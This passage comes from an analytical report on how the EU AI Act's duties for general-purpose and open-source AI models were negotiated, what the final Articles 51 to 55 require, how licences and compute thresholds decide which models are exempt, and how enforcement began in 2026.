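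There is less evidence about Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models. In October it joined the European AI Forum's statement on the presidency's tiers, but nobody from the company had signed the June letter. Meyer reported that the German government enthusiastically championed the company, which had funding from SAP and Bosch.

The claim that this lobbying changed the governments' positions is an inference, and Meyer presented lobbying only as the likely motive. The inference is reasonable for France because of O's connections and the government's own use of Mistral as an example. It is weaker for Germany. Lobbying by the two companies does not explain why Italy joined France and Germany.

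The tiers would also have left Mistral's existing model in the bottom group. In September 2023 the company had released the weights of Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, under an open-source licence. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold eventually adopted, a model of that size would have to train on more than 200 trillion tokens, far more than developers were using at the time. Any concern Mistral had about the top tier would therefore have been about models it hoped to build later.

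Mistral and the open-source coalition both wanted fewer duties on developers who publish weights, but they differed over commercial models. The coalition wanted full duties for models supplied commercially, which could have included those of an investor-backed company like Mistral. Mistral's founders had signed a letter objecting to heavy regulation of foundation models, whatever their licence. The letter was closer to LAION's September position than to the coalition paper.

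### The Commission's compromise and the December agreement

On 19 November, a day after the three governments' paper, the Commission circulated a compromise that replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", kept two tiers, and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Meyer reported that makers of particularly powerful models would have to document them and accept official monitoring, and called this "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted. Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November still made no progress.

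The presidency sent member states a fuller text the next day, in another note titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the EU, 2023). Their ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. The final trilogue began on 6 December, and a draft of that date, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), differs from the presidency's text in several ways:

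| Issue | Presidency text, 28 November | Negotiating draft, 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Creates a presumption of significant market impact | One factor in an annex |
| Standardised model evaluation | Duty for all general-purpose models | Duty for systemic-risk models only |
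| Adversarial testing | Described in the documentation, where applicable | Duty for systemic-risk models |
| Exemption for open-source models | Only a question to member states | Two alternative clauses |

Within eight days, negotiators had moved model evaluation into the top tier and enlarged that tier by lowering its compute threshold. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, which would have put it below the presidency's threshold but above the final one.

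The presidency's figure of 10^26 matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, though the presidency did not cite the order. The 6 December draft used a lower figure without explanation. Parliament had the clearest interest in covering more models, so it may well have asked for the change, but no public document confirms this. Negotiators also made the threshold less rigid than Google had feared. The provider of a model above it could argue that the model posed no systemic risk, and the Commission could designate models below it as systemic-risk models.

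Under both drafts, a provider could use an approved code of practice to demonstrate that it met its duties. A provider that did not follow a code had to show that it complied by other adequate means. Industry thus got a say in the details, as the three governments and Google had wanted, but the duties remained binding.

The negotiators provisionally settled the rules on models in the first part of the final talks. They kept the tiers and the 10^25 threshold, according to a Euractiv report quoted on 7 December in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). They completed the deal on the whole Act on 8 December. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had signed the executives' letter, called the agreement "extremely important" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023), but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source.

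### Where the open-source exemption came from

Parliament's own exemption, in Article 2(5e), did not cover foundation models. The eight open-source groups wanted it to, and the Polish employers' federation Confederation Lewiatan made a similar request in its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023), arguing that the Act should be neutral between technologies.

On 25 September, in an earlier note also called *Preparation for the trilogue*, the presidency asked member states whether they could accept an exemption for open-source AI components other than high-risk systems (Council of the EU, 2023). It wanted to move towards Parliament's position on the scope of the Act, but did not mention models in its question. The October trilogue ended without agreement on scope. In its note of 28 November, the presidency asked about an exemption for open-source AI models "which do not pose a systemic risk".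 This is the first clear trace of today's exemption for models in the available drafts.

The 6 December draft contained two alternatives. Article C(4) would have exempted providers of open models from every duty in Article C "with the exception of paragraph 1(e)", but paragraph 1 of that draft ended at point (d). In the presidency's text of 28 November, point (e) required a public summary of training content. The drafters had probably kept the old lettering, in which case open developers' only duty under Article C would have been to provide that summary.

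The alternative was a new Article 2(x), under which open developers would also have had to publish the summary. Two further duties, one to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and one concerning responsibilities along the value chain, were in square brackets, which mark wording still under negotiation. Euractiv reported on 7 December that both would still apply to open models. A week later, in *A Frankenstein-like approach* (Open Future, 2023), Paul Keller quoted a version that kept the copyright policy but no longer mentioned the value-chain duty. Neither alternative exempted providers of open models with systemic risk.

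Jordan Maris, a former parliamentary adviser who now works for the Open Source Initiative, says he was responsible for creating the open-source exemption. In a 2025 talk, *Why Europe needs the OSAID* (Maris, 2025), he recalled raising open source during Parliament's work on the Act, before ChatGPT came out, and admitted that the exemption was not precise enough. *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (Open Source Initiative, 2025) also credits Parliament with adding it. This account is plausible for the exemption in Article 2(5e), but it does not explain who got the exemption extended to foundation models.

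The presidency's note put the question about open-source models beside one about measuring energy consumption, which Parliament had wanted to regulate, so both may have been concessions to Parliament. The French government also had a reason to want the exemption, since Mistral published its models' weights, but France did not ask for one in its paper with Germany and Italy.

The exemption probably did not come from the coalition paper, which had not called for a full one. Keller, writing for Open Future, which had co-signed the paper, welcomed the tiers but objected to the exemption because it let open developers publish less documentation than closed ones. He thought the tiers alone would have given open developers enough room. Creative Commons' *EU AI Act final version appears to include promising changes* (2023) was more favourable but warned that the details still mattered. The December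 deal combined tiers like those the coalition wanted in July with an exemption closer to what the eight groups had requested in April.

### What best explains the result

The need to merge the Council's and Parliament's texts best explains the tiers. The Commission suggested them in early October, well before France, Germany and Italy published their paper. There is no evidence that the Commission took the idea from the coalition's plan, though Open Future noticed that the two were similar.

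The duties that volunteers had the strongest reasons to oppose had also disappeared by 28 November. The presidency's text did not require providers of open or closed models to have a quality management system, register their models publicly or keep records for ten years. In October, Parliament had already seemed ready to accept only transparency requirements for most models. The open-source groups may have helped to discredit the heavier duties, but the executives and Google had also objected to the burden, and the public record does not show who persuaded the negotiators.

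The three governments probably influenced the codes of practice, which the Commission put into its compromise immediately after their paper, but they failed to stop either binding duties or the tiers. In January 2024, the French government was still considering whether it could assemble a blocking minority, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*. This suggests that it did not see the agreement as a victory.

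Time pressure helped both sides agree. Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and Tudorache called 6 December "the last date" for a deal. He also said that foundation models, police use of biometric identification and the division of enforcement powers were linked and had to be solved together. Parliament may therefore have traded a concession on models for a gain elsewhere, or the reverse. The published drafts do not show whether it did, because they record only changes to the wording.

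## What does the final law ask of open-source models?

The final Act mainly requires a provider that places an open-source general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of the training data. Providers of closed models must also write documentation for the authorities and for downstream firms. If a model has systemic risk, its provider has all of these duties and several more, whatever the licence.

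### The exemptions for models and for systems

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives providers of general-purpose AI models four duties:

- (a) keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request,
- (b) give downstream providers enough information to understand the model and meet their own obligations,
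- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and
- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

Article 53(2) waives points (a) and (b) for providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights along with information on its architecture and use. Article 54(6) also exempts these providers, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing an authorised representative in the EU.

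According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), points (c) and (d) still apply because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. The copyright policy must cover opt-outs, which rightsholders use to exclude their works from text and data mining. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024) recommended starting with robots.txt files, which site owners use to tell automated crawlers what not to collect.

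Neither waiver applies to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which it is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate other models. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason.

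Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks (Osborne, 2025, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, written for the Linux Foundation's European branch).

Article 2(12) separately exempts open-source AI systems, such as a chatbot built around a model, from the Act unless they are prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency rules. As Osborne pointed out, systems outside those categories have no obligations anyway, so the exemption achieves little. It also doesn't change the duties attached to the model inside the system.

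### What became of each duty in Article 28b

The middle column uses the coalition's two groups: "every model" on the market or in service, and the narrower "commercial or large" group. In the last column, "open models" means models that qualify for the exemption.

| Duty in Article 28b | Where the coalition paper wanted it to apply | Fate in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | Every model | Kept for systemic-risk models |
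| Govern training data | Every model | Dropped, but the documentation must describe the data; waived for open models |
| Test for performance, safety and other qualities | Commercial or large | Evaluation and cybersecurity kept for systemic-risk models; the rest dropped |
| Reduce and log energy use | Commercial or large | Dropped, but the documentation must give energy use; waived for open models |
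| Technical documentation and instructions | Every model | Kept; waived for open models |
| Quality management system | Commercial or large | Dropped |
| Registration in an EU database | Commercial or large | Dropped; providers of systemic-risk models notify the Commission |
| Keep documentation for ten years | Commercial or large | Passed to the authorised representatives of non-EU providers; waived for open models |
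| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Every model | Moved to the rules on AI systems |
| Safeguards against illegal content | Every model | Dropped as a general duty on models |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | Every model | Kept for all, and widened to all training content |

Developers of open models below the threshold have no duties on risk assessment, data governance or technical documentation, although the coalition had accepted all three. Volunteers are also exempt from the quality management and record-keeping requirements they had opposed.

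To qualify for the exemption, open developers must still publish information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission expects this to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limits, and what someone needs to build it into a system. Developers can leave out evaluation results and an account of the training process, though a downstream firm might well want them.

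The copyright policy is new, since Article 28b required only a summary. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), Bommasani, Hau and colleagues classified the policy as the only duty on models without systemic risk that requires action rather than just disclosure. They also noted that the maximum fine had risen to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which licences and business models qualify

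The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under them, a provider forfeits the exemption if the licence

- allows only research or non-commercial use,
- forbids redistribution,
- requires another licence above a certain number of users, or
- requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so the model would not qualify.

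The Commission is less clear about restrictions meant to prevent harm. In one paragraph it says that a licence should restrict use only to ensure attribution and comparable terms of distribution. Four paragraphs later it lets licensors prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A provider can probably rely on the later paragraph because it specifically addresses safety, but must judge for itself what is proportionate.

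A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. Recital 103 treats paid technical support as monetisation, which could have disqualified many open-source companies, but the Commission reads it more narrowly. A provider loses the exemption if the model does not work without paid support, if businesses must pay while academics do not, or if the model is available only from a site that charges or shows paid advertisements. Requiring users' personal data has the same effect, unless the provider needs it strictly for security. Providers may still sell optional support and premium versions. A start-up that gives away its weights and sells optional support would therefore keep the exemption, although it would almost certainly count as a commercial provider.

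### Which models and modifications count

The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, so a model that used more compute but can only transcribe speech is outside the definition, while one that used less but has unusually broad abilities could fall within it. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation, explaining that the models below 10^23 FLOP in its original sample came from academic groups and research non-profits and were not representative of what the Act should cover.

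Duties still apply only once a model is supplied commercially. Contrary to the coalition's request, the Commission lists uploading a model to an open repository as an example of placing it on the market. It does not explain when a free upload by volunteers counts as commercial.

In the guidelines, the Commission does answer some of the coalition's other questions. A model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the site that hosts it, and in a collaborative project the provider is usually the coordinator. The Commission also treats every stage of a model's development as the same model, so EleutherAI would not have to document each saved copy separately.

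Anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If they cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk. Their duties cover only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original has systemic risk, in which case Article 55 also applies. This rule largely meets Stability AI's objection about fine-tuning. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

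### BLOOM and the two thresholds

For many language models, the Commission accepts the common rule of thumb

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The model performs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

BLOOM, which the coalition held up as a model of open development, has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens. That gives

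6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

or nearly four times the lower threshold and about a twenty-sixth of the upper one. BLOOM is therefore probably a general-purpose AI model without systemic risk. Someone adapting the whole model would have to train it on more than about 122 billion further tokens to become a provider.

BLOOM would probably fail the Commission's test for the exemption because of its licence. The licence lets anyone download, modify and share the model but prohibits certain uses, including giving medical advice and publishing generated text without saying that a machine wrote it. The ban on medical advice is aimed at a safety risk, but it applies however careful the user is. The labelling rule covers even harmless text, so it is hard to describe as a proportionate response to a significant risk. Without the exemption, BLOOM's provider would have to prepare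 the full documentation required by points (a) and (b).

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model if they cannot redo past work, and they do not have to reconstruct information about training data that is missing or disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. A research collaboration released BLOOM in 2022, so its provider could also argue that the release was not commercial.

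GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's model in the 2023 Stanford study, had 20 billion parameters and was trained on about 470 billion tokens. The formula gives just under 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so EleutherAI would probably have none of the duties for general-purpose AI models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta would have to meet every duty in Articles 53 to 55 even if the model had a fully open licence, although the August 2027 deadline applies to this model too.

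### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The European Commission said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it would still try technical discussions first.

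Providers can use the code of practice, completed in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the copyright chapter applies to an exempt open model. Mistral, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Providers that don't sign may receive more requests for information.

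The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reported that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The news service MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as recipients of questions about security. Google also publishes the open-weight Gemma models, but the reported questions were not about open release. Because so many companies received requests, other open-weight developers were probably among them, though no public list confirms this.

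Outsiders can most easily check the training-data summary, since it is the only one of these documents that providers must publish. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a research group in Dublin, reported finding 39 summaries and thought 20 models lacked one, not counting older models with a 2027 deadline. It generally graded the summaries C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them.

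AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but an open licence would not exempt the others from publishing a summary. The auditors may have missed some summaries, because they found several only after a long search.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. Other changes could still affect open developers. Article 25(4) now expressly includes suppliers of AI models among those who must have a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses their work. The agreement must specify the information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. A developer who publishes weights may never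 hear from the firms that use them, and the article does not specify whether a licence with good documentation would be enough. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, so the legislators or the Commission have time to clarify this.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that is their purpose or if they lack reasonable safeguards. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems from the ban. But under Recital 12, the corrections a provider must make after misuse can depend on how it distributes the system, for example as an open-source release.

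### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched public Hugging Face repositories of models, datasets and applications created up to 2 September 2026. They searched repository cards (the pages that describe each repository), discussions and records of changes for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. Two people independently classified the matches, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93.

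Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards (0.033 per cent) mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,012 described models, and 955 of those contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two. Some owners said that their model complied, while others passed responsibility to users. In nine cards, owners claimed that the Act or part of it did not apply. One of these cards presented the 10^23 figure as a limit in the Act, though it appears only in the guidelines.

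The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced in one discussion that it had "officially deprecated" both models, partly to prepare for the Act's 2026 requirements and partly to tidy up its range of models. This is therefore weak evidence that the law drove an open model off the market. If these 2022 models counted as general-purpose, their provider would have had until 2027 to meet the Act's duties on such models. The owner may instead have meant the rules on labelling AI-generated images, which began to apply to systems in August 2026.

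The low number of mentions does not show that developers are breaking the law. Most of the repositories probably contain small models, light modifications, datasets or demonstrations for which Article 53 imposes no duties. Providers of older models have another year to comply. The Act does not require anyone to mention it on a card, and AIAL found that large companies often publish their summaries elsewhere, so a provider could comply fully without appearing in the search results. A card that claims compliance may also be wrong.

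### Criticisms of the exemption

Critics worry that the exemption rewards companies for calling restricted models open source. The Open Source Initiative complained about this in 2025, and Bommasani and colleagues had already noted that many open-weight models lack a licence that meets the Initiative's standard. The Commission's licence test excludes the most obvious cases, but providers judge for themselves whether they pass, and nobody checks before release. Earlier research had found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, which led Mojica-Hanke and colleagues to suspect that many publishers there wrongly assume they are exempt.

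A company that mislabels its model as open-source avoids only paperwork, because below the systemic-risk threshold closed models have no testing or risk-reduction duties under Article 55 either. The mislabeling mainly harms downstream firms, which lose their right to documentation. Keller's 2023 complaint that open developers could end up disclosing less than closed ones therefore still has some merit.

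Another criticism is that providers lose the exemption for the most capable models, whose open release would most help researchers and small firms that would otherwise rent from a large company. The best reply is that nobody can recall a published model, so providers should evaluate it and assess its risks before release. Losing the exemption is also unlikely to affect volunteers, who probably cannot pay for training above 10^25 FLOP. But other duties are poorly suited to open models. A provider that cannot see how people use its model will miss many incidents, and protecting the weights from theft achieves little once anyone can download them.

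Critics also consider compute a poor measure of risk. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Under the Commission's counting rules, when a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model does not count, so the small model can gain abilities that its own total does not reflect. The threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI estimated that eight models exceeded it in August 2024, according to Bommasani and colleagues, and 25 by February 2025, according to Osborne.

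Because such errors can go in both directions, the law lets providers contest a classification and lets the Commission designate models. Designation works reasonably well for a model behind an API, because the provider can change the model or restrict access to it. If the Commission designates an open model after release, the provider has to reduce the risks of a model that other people already have on their own computers.
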